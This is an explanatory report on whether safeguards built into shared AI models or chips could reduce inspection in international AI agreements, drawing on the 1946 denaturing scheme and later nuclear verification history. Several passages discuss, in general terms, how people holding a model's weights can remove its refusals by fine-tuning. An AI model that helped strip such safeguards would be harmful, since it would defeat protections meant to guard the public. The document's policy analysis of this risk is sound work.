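# Technical safeguards as substitutes for inspection in international AI agreements

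## Shared AI models and the problem of checking an agreement

States that share powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models, or agree to limit them, need some way to check that the other parties comply. The traditional way is inspection, in which a party to the agreement or an international agency sends people or instruments to look. Governments dislike inspection, sometimes enough to reject an agreement over it. A possible alternative is a built-in safeguard, which makes a model given to another country, or the chip that runs it, resist dangerous use even when nobody is watching. The idea predates AI. In 1946, American officials hoped that "denaturing" atomic fuel, which means mixing the explosive material with another isotope of the same element, would make the fuel safe enough to distribute under lighter supervision.

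### Models, weights and copies

An AI model of the kind at issue is a very large mathematical function that takes in text, images or other data and computes an output, such as an answer, a computer program or the next step in a longer task. Its weights, the numbers it learns in training, determine what it computes. The developer starts with more or less random weights, runs enormous quantities of data through the model on thousands of specialised chips, and repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights until the outputs improve. Training a leading model takes months and a great deal of money and electricity, and it produces a file containing the weights.

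The file for a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. Anyone who has the file can copy, run and alter the model. The usual way to alter it is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further, at a small fraction of the original cost. Most fine-tuning is harmless. A hospital, for example, might use it to teach a general model the format of its records. But the same mathematical procedure can also make a model less likely to refuse requests that its developer trained it to refuse.

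A shared model is one whose weights pass to other states or to the public, so that the supplier no longer controls its use. An open-weight model is the extreme case, since anyone can download it. Developers can avoid this loss of control by keeping the weights on their own servers and having users send requests over the internet. The developer can then log requests, block some of them, suspend accounts, or repair a fault for everyone at once.

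Recalling a model is close to impossible once its weights have been shared. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them. Within about two weeks, somebody had posted a link to the files on a public message board. Meta sent takedown notices, but copies stayed in circulation. A country that regrets supplying a reactor can stop sending fuel, but anyone with a copy of a model can run it with just chips and power, and needs nothing further from its developer.

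### Verification, and why states resist inspection

Verification is any means by which one party to an agreement checks that another is keeping it. Examples include satellite photographs, seismometers that detect nuclear tests, and production figures that one government declares and another cross-checks. Inspection is the kind of verification that gives people or instruments access to another party's sites, records or systems. The best-known inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, and spend much of their time counting and measuring nuclear material.

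No verification system catches every violation, and it does not have to. Warning time, the time between detecting a violation and the violator gaining a usable capability, matters more. A year of warning allows other states to negotiate, impose sanctions or prepare a defence, while a week leaves little time for any of these.

Verification is intrusive because a party must grant access and give up some secrecy and freedom of action so that others can check its compliance. Military secrecy is an obvious obstacle. An inspector who can see enough to confirm that a site is innocent can usually see other things too, and governments have exploited this. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to listen in on Iraqi communications. Similarly, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026) reported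 in July that former US officials defended AI safety talks with China partly because the talks give the US insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. If one side values talks alone for the intelligence they provide, the other would probably be reluctant to let inspectors into its data centres.

Commercial secrets raise a similar difficulty. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate, and in 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added visits to laboratories and factories, arguing that it put national security and confidential business information at risk. The problem is probably worse for AI, because an inspector with unrestricted access to a model's weights could, in principle, leave with the entire product, while an inspector who weighs a uranium cylinder does not leave with the uranium.

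States object to inspection on grounds of sovereignty, partly from pride and partly for practical reasons. A data centre that trains AI models may also hold bank records, medical files and government correspondence, and few states want foreign officials to have the right to enter at short notice. States resent unequal duties too. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, for example, requires states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspection but places no such duty on the five it recognises as nuclear powers.

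### Three kinds of bargain

How much a built-in safeguard could help depends on what the parties have promised each other. Three kinds of promise come up often, and each requires checking something different.

In a supply bargain, a state with leading models gives them to states that agree not to build their own. The recipients get the benefits early and cheaply, and the supplier reduces the number of places where a dangerous model might appear. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a roughly similar bargain, in which states renounce nuclear weapons and get access to peaceful nuclear technology. The supplier could try to keep control by hosting the model on its own servers, but a recipient that has given up its own industry may well refuse to depend on a service that a foreign government can read or switch off. The supplier would then have to hand over the weights. It would have two worries: that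 the recipient will use the shared model for forbidden purposes, such as designing a pathogen or attacking a power grid, and that it will secretly train another model. A safeguard inside the shared model can address misuse of that model, but not a secret training run.

Under a mutual limit, rivals each promise to keep their own AI development below some line, such as a maximum training run size. No model changes hands, so there is no shared model to protect, and any safeguard would have to be built into the chips. Each side fears that the other will carry on in secret, and that fear already affects what companies do. When Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, announced a precautionary slowdown in September 2026, the announcement came with a warning that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi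 summit?* (2026). A slowdown by one side does not settle that worry, but a mutual limit might if each side could check the other.

A release rule is an agreement among many states that any openly released model must carry built-in safeguards. Initial checks look easy because the weights are public, so any party can download and test them without a site visit. But people who download the model can then try to remove the safeguards, and unprotected models from before the rule, or from countries outside it, remain available.

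For any of these bargains, the strength of a built-in safeguard depends on who is attacking it. Tamper resistance is the degree to which the safeguard survives deliberate attempts to remove it, measured in compute, money, data or skill. Undoing time is how long a capable party needs to remove it and restore the dangerous capability. In an agreement between states, the undoing time is an afternoon if a government laboratory can do this in an afternoon, even if a hobbyist would need a year.

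### Washington and Beijing in 2026

The most prominent talks between rivals, those between the United States and China, are still a long way from a mutual limit. The two governments agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new round of talks on AI safety. They held the first session in September as part of a round of trade consultations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). A few days later, President Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington, and the two sides announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents.

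*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions of what they agreed. The wording is nearly identical, except that the American version replaces "AI" with "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for the technology. The two governments agreed to a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for "incidents", a word that neither version defines. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that it was unclear what would be serious enough to justify using the channel, or what each side would then tell the other. Neither version limits anyone's models or provides for verification.

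Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe but have also said AI is valuable for global competition, which makes bold joint action very difficult. The analysts in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* saw no major breakthrough in the summit, but thought its working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

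Some Chinese commentary called for the November round to go further. 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposed an agenda in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What Will the November China-US AI Dialogue Discuss?"). The two sides would first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents each must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens to a party that fails to report. Consequences for failing to report are the closest thing to enforcement in the public discussion. But a duty to report is weak verification on its own, because the party that hides an incident may be the only one that knows about it.

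The November results were more limited than that. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) records that on November 10 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent announced that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without human involvement. His account, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), includes nothing on how either country would check the other. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted at the end of the month that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Neither government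 appears to have published an account of the dialogue session itself.

This promise would be very hard for outsiders to check. A satellite cannot show whether an officer weighed a machine's recommendation or merely clicked through it, and the records that might settle the matter are inside command systems that no military will open to a rival. In practice Washington was relying instead on restricting China's access to advanced AI chips. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department tightened those restrictions, including on chips that Chinese entities rent in data centres abroad. Bessent also said that Chinese buyers were ordering few of the chips they could still license, because China was trying to build its own supply. If China buys fewer exported chips, any scheme that depends on safeguards in those chips would cover less of its computing.

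Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 2026) proposed that the US and China next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Such requirements would be easier to check, because tests before release leave documents and results that a verifier can ask to see. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### The dispute over open weights

A release rule would have to settle a dispute over open-weight models that the AI industry has not yet settled. Supporters of these models, who put their case in an open letter in 2026, can point to real advantages. Outside researchers can examine an open-weight model directly. A company or ministry can adapt it to a local language or a specialised job, and can run it on its own machines, so that no foreign supplier can read its requests or cut it off. Open release also keeps an important technology from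 being controlled by a few firms. These are strong reasons for a state with no leading developer of its own, and much the same reasons would make it want weights rather than hosted access in a supply bargain.

Critics of open-weight models argue first that releasing one is irreversible. A company that finds a dangerous use of a hosted model can block it the same day, but it can't do so once the weights have been copied to a million hard drives. Anthropic takes a position between the two camps, supporting open-weight models only when they lack dangerous capabilities. It sells access to closed models, so it has a commercial interest in this position, though that does not make the position wrong.

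The condition is also stricter than it may look. Unlike a model that never learned how to make a nerve agent, a model that learned it but refuses to explain still has the capability, and somebody with the weights may be able to remove the refusal. Most of what people call safety in today's models is this kind of refusal. If refusals are easy to remove, a release rule that requires built-in safeguards gives much less protection than one that requires the capability to be absent, and the parties would have to argue about which capabilities are too dangerous to release at all. If some safeguards hold up even against people who have the weights, the parties could compromise by letting capable models circulate with the worst uses blocked. Supporters of open release and more cautious developers would both give up rather little. The compromise is attractive enough to warrant a little suspicion until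 somebody shows that the safeguards work.

### Two meanings of "safeguards"

The word "safeguards" causes confusion when nuclear and AI specialists talk to each other. In nuclear policy, it means the IAEA's accounting, monitoring and inspection of nuclear material. In AI, it usually means a protection inside the product, such as training that leads a model to refuse certain requests. The two meanings are nearly opposite, because a built-in protection is meant to work when nobody is checking. A proposal for "more safeguards and less inspection" makes sense to an AI engineer but sounds contradictory to a nuclear specialist, so it is clearer to use full names such as "IAEA safeguards" and "built-in safeguards".

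The question is how far safeguards built into the models that states share, or into the chips that run them, could reduce the inspection that an international AI agreement needs.

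## What denaturing promised in 1946

At the start of 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and its officials accepted that other countries would eventually build them. The United Nations was about to create an Atomic Energy Commission to work out international control, and the American delegate would need a plan. Secretary of State James Byrnes gave the problem to a committee under Under Secretary Dean Acheson, which passed most of the work to five consultants. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal electricity agency. Their leading scientist was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos bomb laboratory. The other three were senior executives from New Jersey Bell Telephone, Monsanto and General Electric.

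The five spent seven weeks on the problem and said they started far apart and finished in complete agreement. On March 28, the State Department published their work, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, by Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), as a basis for public discussion, not a statement of policy. Most people call it the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, and its text is online as Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

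### Why inspection alone would not do

The consultants first considered and unanimously rejected the obvious scheme, in which nations would outlaw the bomb, each would develop atomic energy for peaceful purposes, and international inspectors would check that nobody cheated. Their technical reason was that power and bomb programmes use the same mines and much the same plants for most of the process. A uranium mine or a plutonium-producing reactor is therefore consistent with either, so an inspector who sees one has to judge what the operator intends to do next.

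Inspecting for diversion would take many people. The consultants' example was a gaseous diffusion plant, which concentrates the explosive kind of uranium by pumping uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers. One plant would need 300 inspectors for any real hope of catching a diversion. They would have to check the accounts and gauges, question people of any rank, and keep track of where scientists, technologists and probably students were working. They would also have to know the plant as well as its operators did and keep up with research, because they could not look for a process they had never heard of.

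The consultants doubted that able scientists would want to work as inspectors, a job the consultants considered dreary. They expected trouble from having so many foreigners with special privileges and access to industrial secrets, and thought Americans would resent them as much as anyone else would. They also expected that a government would sooner or later bribe or threaten an inspector, or be accused of it.

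The Acheson-Lilienthal Report puts most weight on rivalry between nations. If every country may run plants that it could convert to weapons, each has reason to fear that the others will convert theirs, and that fear gives it a motive for a secret programme. Rich deposits of uranium and thorium also occur in relatively few places, and the chapter on rivalry in Atomic Archive's text warns that competition for them could produce intolerable tensions. Inspectors cannot remove the fear that motivates secret programmes, and their questions constantly remind countries of their mutual distrust.

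The consultants still called inspection a vital component of any system. They wanted to find out what else had to be in place before it could be limited and simple enough to work. A built-in safeguard in an AI agreement would similarly make inspection more manageable rather than replace it.

### An authority for the dangerous work

They proposed an international Atomic Development Authority, which would carry out the dangerous activities itself. It would own the world's useful uranium and thorium or, in the words of Atomic Archive's chapter on its functions, control them "under effective leasing arrangements". It would also run the separation plants and the plutonium-producing reactors, and do any research on atomic explosives.

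This arrangement largely removes the need to judge intent. If only the Authority may mine uranium, anybody else's mine is a violation, whatever its owner plans. Nuclear Policy 101's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan*, a set of lecture notes, quotes the consultants' comparison of such a mine to a "red light". The consultants' criteria for any workable plan, listed in Atomic Archive's text, included danger signals that are unambiguous and come early enough for other nations to respond. An illegal mine meets both conditions because it is plainly a violation and its owner is still years from having a bomb.

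But the consultants did not want the Authority to run everything. They thought a complete monopoly would be hard to live under and would bring back, in milder form, the irritation, suspicion and deceit they had objected to in inspection. So they divided atomic activities into dangerous and safe ones. An activity was dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing plutonium or concentrated uranium, and turning these into a weapon. An activity was safe if, with minimal supervision, it was physically incapable of contributing to a bomb, whatever the operators intended. Nations and private companies could carry out safe activities under licence.

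Without denaturing, the safe class would have been rather small. Radioactive tracers for medicine and research belonged in it anyway, and a research reactor could qualify if it contained too little material to matter. But the consultants had in mind power stations of 100,000 to 1,000,000 kilowatts, each with enough fuel for a small number of weapons. Denaturing the fuel allowed them to put such a station in the safe class. Under their proposed rule, an installation was safe if its fuel was both denatured and small in quantity, might be safe with some supervision if it met only one of these conditions, and was dangerous if it had large amounts of undenatured material.

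Denaturing therefore reduced policing indirectly, by increasing the number of activities that needed little of it. The Authority did not have to manage power stations that moved into the safe class, and these stations needed only light inspection. Denaturing also made the plan easier to accept, because governments and companies would get a large part of a promising new industry.

### How to spoil a bomb material

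Isotopes are varieties of an element that behave alike chemically but differ slightly in weight and sometimes greatly in how their nuclei react. Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. When a neutron splits a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus releases energy and more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. A reactor keeps this chain reaction going at a steady rate. A bomb has to burn as much of its fuel as possible in the instant before it blows itself apart, which requires highly concentrated fuel, according to the UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946). Uranium-235 diluted with enough uranium-238 will still run a suitable reactor but will not make a bomb. Nuclear Policy 101 identifies this mixture with what the industry now calls low-enriched uranium.

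Because the isotopes are chemically alike, no ordinary chemical process will take the uranium-238 out again. Separating them takes a plant that sorts atoms by their very small difference in weight, like those the wartime bomb project built at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. The new plant could be much smaller, though, because most of the sorting would already have been done when the fuel was made. A kilogram of uranium-235 is spread through about 140 kilograms of natural uranium. The consultants published no figure for how dilute denatured fuel would be, but at 20 per cent uranium-235, for example, the same kilogram would be in 5 kilograms of fuel.

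A reactor makes plutonium when uranium-238 absorbs a neutron and turns, after a few days, into plutonium-239, the isotope that bomb designers want. If the plutonium stays in the reactor, some of it absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240, which splits spontaneously and releases neutrons at random. In the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, conventional explosives squeezed a lump of plutonium until it was dense enough to explode. A stray neutron can start the chain reaction before the squeeze is complete, so that the bomb bursts early and releases much less energy.

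Plutonium-240 makes a bomb of that design weaker and less predictable, but not impossible. A better design can reduce the problem. According to Nuclear Policy 101, weapon scientists had thought of two improvements before the first test in July 1945, a hollow core and a core suspended inside a gap, but considered them too risky to try in the first bombs. Tests in the late 1940s proved that they worked. A violator therefore needs a separation plant to undo the denaturing of uranium, but may need only a better bomb design to use denatured plutonium. Later agreements had to treat plutonium from power stations as potential bomb material for this reason.

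Another weakness of the uranium method was that denatured fuel makes some plutonium as it burns, because the isotope that dilutes the uranium-235 turns into plutonium. The consultants had expected a reactor running on this fuel to produce no new bomb material as long as nobody put extra uranium or thorium inside it. The safety of denatured uranium therefore depended partly on the weaker fix for plutonium.

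### The limits that the consultants set

The consultants were more careful about denaturing than many of their readers. In the chapter on safe and dangerous activities in Atomic Archive's text, they accept denatured power stations as safe only with "a minimum of reasonable supervision" of their design, construction and operation. One reason was that an operator might replace some of the reactor's inert parts with uranium or thorium, which would absorb neutrons and become new bomb material. Inspectors would therefore still have to read the blueprints, watch the construction and visit the finished station, though this is much less inspection than putting 300 inspectors in one plant.

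The consultants also estimated how long the protection would last. A country that wanted to turn a power station's fuel into weapons would have to shut down the reactor, remove the radioactive waste products from the fuel, separate the denaturant, and build plants for making bombs. The consultants thought these steps would be difficult and spectacular, and that about two or three years might pass between diverting the fuel and producing a small number of weapons. This delay is an undoing time in the sense that matters for AI models. It would give other nations time to act, but the consultants never promised that the material would stay harmless permanently.

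Denaturing also could not make the plants that produced the fuel safe, because they had to handle the material before it was denatured. They therefore stayed in the dangerous class and under the Authority. These plants would also generate electricity as a by-product. The consultants calculated that each kilowatt from a safe power station would need about one kilowatt from a dangerous one, so around half of any large atomic power industry would remain an international monopoly. They said openly that the safe operations were possible only because dangerous ones ran at the same time.

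Finally, the consultants warned that the line between safe and dangerous "will not stay fixed". They did not rule out, in principle, that new developments could make denatured material usable in bombs. They wanted the Authority to do its own research partly so that it could keep redrawing the line, and thought no agency unable to do this deserved confidence. *The Baruch Plan*, a study written for the US Congress (Wu 1972), records that they also asked how the Authority could take a supposedly safe activity back from national hands after a discovery had shown it to be dangerous. This would be difficult if power stations in twenty countries already held the fuel.

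### The scientists' correction

The published report did not explain how denaturing worked, because the technical facts were secret. Readers had to take it on trust, and some believed it could do more than the consultants had claimed. Time, the American news magazine, called the passage on denaturing the "heart & soul" of the report and said the plan's effectiveness depended on it. This was an overstatement, because an Authority that owned the mines and ran the dangerous plants would have given some security even without denaturing.

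Major General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime Manhattan Project to build the bomb, then called together a group of its scientists to clear the matter up. The State Department (1946) released their statement on April 9, twelve days after the report. The twelve signatories included Hans Bethe, Glenn Seaborg and Luis Alvarez. Two others, Oppenheimer and Charles Thomas of Monsanto, had helped write the report as consultants, so the statement was partly their correction of how the public had read their own work.

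The scientists wrote that a control system based solely on denaturing could not provide adequate safety, and that the report had never claimed it could. For some materials, the denaturant would reduce a weapon's effectiveness "by a large factor" but would not rule out a weapon. They lacked the information to value denaturing precisely, though they thought it would most probably help within the larger plan.

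They estimated that building separation plants and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take between one and three years. If the plants already existed and were ready to run, it would take some months. They said it would be unwise to count on denaturing for even a year unless there was "reasonable assurance that such plants do not exist".

Under an agreement, how much warning denaturing gives other countries depends on whether the country diverting the fuel already has a separation plant. Suppose that country needs a time T to turn denatured fuel into bombs, and the others notice the diversion after a delay D. Their warning time is T − D. If T is two years and D is six months, they have eighteen months to respond. If the country has a separation plant ready, T might be four months, and with the same six-month delay the bombs would exist before anyone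 noticed the diversion.

Denaturing makes T longer, and inspecting the fuel makes D shorter. Other countries also need inspection to know T, because T depends on whether the violator has a separation plant. The value of denaturing therefore depended on inspection. A government that relied on denaturing instead of looking for hidden plants would have had no good reason to expect the delay of two or three years that made denaturing attractive.

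Searching for hidden plants is also especially intrusive. Counting fuel at a declared power station affects one site, whereas a hidden separation plant could be anywhere in the country. Later in 1946, the UN Atomic Energy Commission set out what an international agency would need for such a search, including freedom to travel, a right of entry where there were grounds for suspicion, ground and air surveys, and regular government reports on specialised equipment. Separation plants were large and used a great deal of electricity, which made them easier to find. But an operator might split one into smaller units, and a plant that only had to undo denaturing would already be smaller than Oak Ridge.

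The Commission admitted that any search good enough to find secret plants would also reveal activities unrelated to atomic energy. The Soviet expert, Professor Alexandrov, declined to discuss the proposals for air and ground surveys for much the same reason, saying they concerned economic and other matters more than hidden uranium mining and refining. It is hard to see how a country that would not discuss aerial photographs could have provided the scientists' "reasonable assurance."

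Denaturing looks somewhat better against an open violation. If a government expels the Authority's staff and seizes a power station, everybody knows at once, so D is close to zero and all of T counts as warning. In its topics for further study on seizure, the Commission included the possibility of making power materials unsuitable for weapons. But T still depends on whether the government has prepared a separation plant in advance.

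### Doubts in Washington

Before the consultants' plan became public, two members of Acheson's committee, the chemist James Conant and Groves, objected that it played down the need for inspection and described inspection too negatively. Wu reports that Conant considered free access for inspectors vital. Another member, John McCloy, wondered whether the plan might help open up Soviet society, but Acheson did not think atomic control could settle the basic quarrel between the United States and the Soviet Union. Lilienthal readily agreed to changes, although the tone stayed negative. Conant and Groves then signed the committee's letter of March 17, which described the report as the most constructive analysis of international control they had seen. In the letter, the committee also praised an agency with positive functions "coupled with powers of inspection and supervision", which was perhaps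 as much reassurance as Conant and Groves could get.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present an American plan to the United Nations. During the preparations, Baruch said that denaturing had raised false hopes, and in his opening speech to the Commission on June 14 he warned that the public seemed to overrate it as a safety measure. His advisers also had less faith than the consultants in international ownership of mines. One, a mining engineer, thought it would be difficult to manage, and another preferred more inspection to more ownership. Acheson objected that the Soviet Union would not accept inspection as the main safeguard.

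### The Baruch Plan and its failure

Baruch presented the consultants' scheme but added specified penalties for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape. A history from Y-12, the weapons plant at Oak Ridge, calls this totally unacceptable to the Soviets. On June 19 their representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead a ban on the production, possession and use of atomic weapons. Only the United States had any, so the ban would have disarmed one side, and Soviet statements on how to enforce it remained vague. In July Gromyko rejected the American proposals both as a whole and in their separate parts.

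The disagreements were about who would control what, in which order, and whether the veto would apply. The United States wanted a working system of control before it gave up its bombs and its secrets. The Soviet Union wanted to keep its freedom of action and its privacy. One historian Wu quotes thought the Soviet government was especially anxious to hide how weak the war had left the country. On December 31, 1946, ten of the Commission's twelve members approved a first report based largely on the American plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. A second report in 1947 also failed to produce agreement, and in its third, in May 1948, the Commission admitted that the talks had reached an impasse. The Soviet Union vetoed all three in the Security Council that summer. The General Assembly backed the majority's plan in a nonbinding vote of 40 to 6. In November 1949, after the Soviet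 Union had tested its own bomb, the Assembly agreed to suspend the work.

Denaturing played little part in the collapse of the Baruch Plan. Wu attributes this to doubts about denaturing's reliability and to Soviet opposition to international ownership and inspection, which left little reason to argue over the details. The plan's failure is therefore weak evidence about whether denaturing could have worked. It is better evidence that a technical fix can do little for an agreement when the parties reject the inspection the fix still requires.

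The Commission treated power stations running on denatured fuel as an unproven suggestion. To the extent that the method proved feasible and effective, a country that diverted the fuel would need large plants and appreciable time before it could use the fuel in weapons. Even a reactor designed not to make new fuel would need monitoring, because its owner could rebuild it for another purpose.

The UN Atomic Energy Commission in some ways trusted inspection more than the consultants had. It thought inspectors with unrestricted access could guard declared mines and refineries, and that licensing and periodic visits would be enough for small research reactors. But it wanted the international agency to manage the separation plants and almost all the plants that extracted plutonium, because nobody could yet measure the material going through them accurately enough, and a thief could pass off stolen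 material as normal processing losses.

Wu wrote in 1972 that the American position on denaturing had rested on a technology forecast, and that after 25 years the principle "remained undemonstrated in practice". Wu considered this a case where scientific advisers' forecasts would not have met the diplomats' needs. That judgment seems too harsh for uranium, because by 1972 many power stations were running on uranium too dilute for a bomb, but it seems fair for plutonium, which those same stations were producing every day.

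## How nuclear agreements later used technical means in place of inspectors

Interest in denaturing continued after the plan that made it famous had ended. As nuclear power stations spread, governments had to decide how closely to monitor the uranium going into them and the plutonium coming out. In both cases, some people argued that the material's isotopic makeup made some of the inspection unnecessary. A related idea arose in the talks on banning nuclear tests, where the Soviet Union offered to accept sealed instruments on its territory, hoping to avoid most foreign inspections. The three cases had quite different outcomes.

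### Plutonium from power stations

Normal operation of a power reactor makes its plutonium less suitable for weapons, because plutonium-240 builds up the longer the fuel stays in the reactor. Operators of military reactors remove the fuel early to avoid this, while power companies leave it in to get more electricity from it. Plutonium discharged from a typical power reactor is about 59 per cent plutonium-239 and 21 per cent plutonium-240, according to *Explosive Properties of Reactor-Grade Plutonium* (Mark, von Hippel and Lyman, 2009). The US government now calls plutonium "weapon-grade" if it has less than 7 per cent plutonium-240, "reactor-grade" if it has 19 per cent or more, and "fuel-grade" if it falls in between.

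People in the nuclear industry thought reactor-grade plutonium was useless for bombs for two reasons. Its plutonium-240 emits stray neutrons, which can set a bomb off too early, and it is awkward to handle and store because it produces more heat and radiation than weapons-grade plutonium. Whether they were right mattered because several countries extract plutonium from spent fuel and recycle it into new fuel. If no government could make a bomb from that plutonium, countries could store and trade it under light supervision.

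Weapon designers disagreed. In 1976 Robert Selden, an American designer, called the concept of denatured plutonium "fallacious". J. Carson Mark, who had headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos from 1947 to 1972, later concluded that plutonium is potentially explosive however long it has been in a reactor, and that reactor-grade plutonium does not make a basic weapon appreciably harder to design. It is somewhat more hazardous to handle, but the same precautions suffice. An early start to the chain reaction makes the explosion smaller, but even a small nuclear explosion is catastrophic. Mark and colleagues therefore wrote that the need for safeguards on separated plutonium "applies essentially equally to all grades".

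The US government also had evidence from a nuclear test. In 1977 it disclosed that in 1962 it had successfully exploded a device made with reactor-grade plutonium. The Department of Energy's *Additional Information Concerning Underground Nuclear Weapon Test of Reactor-Grade Plutonium* added a few details in 1994. The underground explosion in Nevada used plutonium supplied by Britain and had a yield of less than 20 kilotons (the equivalent of 20,000 tons of TNT). The department did not release the exact yield or the proportion of plutonium-240.

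The grade of the plutonium used in the 1962 test is open to dispute because the definition of reactor-grade later changed. In 1962 American officials applied the term to anything above 7 per cent plutonium-240, and the Department of Energy never said whether it was using the old definition or the new one when it described the test. Bruno Pellaud, a former deputy head of the IAEA, cited an unnamed source who put the material's plutonium-240 content at 12 per cent. Australia's safeguards office eventually settled on 14 to 18 per cent. If either is right, the test used what the government would now call fuel-grade plutonium, and is weaker evidence about the plutonium from power stations.

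Jones (2013) argued in *What Was the Pu-240 Content of the Plutonium…?* that the plutonium used in the test contained 20 to 23 per cent plutonium-240. Mark had said in 1993 that the test used the highest plutonium-240 content available. The American plutonium works at Hanford had tried to make 20 per cent material in the late 1950s but failed because the fuel kept rupturing, though the attempt yielded about 10 kilograms at 15 per cent. The United States would have had no reason to ask Britain for plutonium with a lower plutonium-240 content than it already had. Britain had been testing fuel for its new power stations in its military reactors, and by mid-1962 some of that fuel contained plutonium with 20 to 23 per cent plutonium-240.

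This is good detective work, though Jones concedes that none of the evidence directly shows what was in the device. The argument relies heavily on one remark Mark made three decades after the event. Jones has also long opposed plutonium fuel, and was on the research team that pressed the US government in 1976 to acknowledge its dangers.

The main dissenter, Alexander DeVolpi, is a retired reactor physicist from Argonne National Laboratory and himself an advocate of recycling plutonium. He suspects that officials overstated the test's success, and asks why the government still withholds figures that it has published for many other tests. He also points out that no country appears to have put reactor-grade plutonium into its arsenal, as one would expect if the material made unreliable weapons. Jones replies that a country without weapon-grade plutonium would be choosing between an inferior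 bomb and no bomb, and that Sweden and Pakistan both once planned to use reactor-grade plutonium. DeVolpi, however, describes Sweden's programme as using only weapon-grade material.

DeVolpi and the Energy Department disagree more about the history than about what matters for inspection. DeVolpi accepts that a state might, in theory, produce a destructive explosion from reactor-grade plutonium, and that even one kiloton would do terrible damage. Inspectors have to consider what a government could do with its material, even if its military wouldn't want the resulting weapon in a permanent arsenal. The Energy Department said its conclusion rested on its whole database of tests and its ability to predict results, as well as on the 1962 explosion. A different plutonium-240 figure for that device would therefore change the official case only slightly. Outsiders can't check the rest of that case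 because the database is secret.

Some advocates wanted the IAEA to treat reactor-grade plutonium as a separate category and stop inspecting it. Olli Heinonen, a former head of the agency's safeguards department, recalls in the foreword to Jones (2018), *Reactor-Grade Plutonium and Nuclear Weapons*, that the IAEA consulted the states with nuclear weapons and decided against this. The agency counts 8 kilograms of plutonium of any grade as enough for a possible bomb, unless at least 80 per cent of it is plutonium-238, an isotope that makes up only one or two per cent of the plutonium in ordinary spent fuel.

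Power-station plutonium therefore got no reduction in inspection, even though its isotopes do make it a worse bomb material. A country can overcome this handicap with design skill, which inspectors cannot count or seal. A safeguard built into an AI model would have the same weakness if a skilled team could get round it without special equipment.

### Low-enriched uranium

Technical safeguards have worked for uranium, under certain conditions. The IAEA classes uranium containing 20 per cent or more uranium-235 as "highly enriched". It counts this as direct-use material, meaning that a country could make a bomb from it without enriching it further. Uranium below 20 per cent is "low-enriched" and would have to be enriched further before it could be used in a bomb. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to around 4 or 5 per cent.

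The agency turns this physical difference into numbers. A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of material from which it cannot rule out somebody making a bomb, allowing for losses along the way. "Conversion time" is how long it would take to turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon. The 2022 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* gives these values:

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
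|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a pure compound, 1–3 months in spent fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | The same |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

The difference is larger when measured in total uranium instead of uranium-235. At 4 per cent enrichment, 75 kilograms of uranium-235 is contained in 1,875 kilograms of uranium, or about four of the fuel assemblies that go into a large power reactor. At 90 per cent, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 is contained in about 28 kilograms of uranium. Four large, individually numbered assemblies are much harder to steal unnoticed than 28 kilograms of uranium.

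IAEA agreements also use a unit called the effective kilogram to help set how much routine inspection a site can receive. For uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more, it is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment. A tonne of uranium at 4 per cent counts as 1.6 effective kilograms (1,000 × 0.04²), while a tonne at 90 per cent counts as 810.

Inspectors still visit, but less often. The IAEA's traditional goal is to detect a diversion within about one month for fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and about one year for low-enriched uranium. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes an older IAEA text explaining that detection time should roughly match conversion time, the time needed to turn the material into weapon components.

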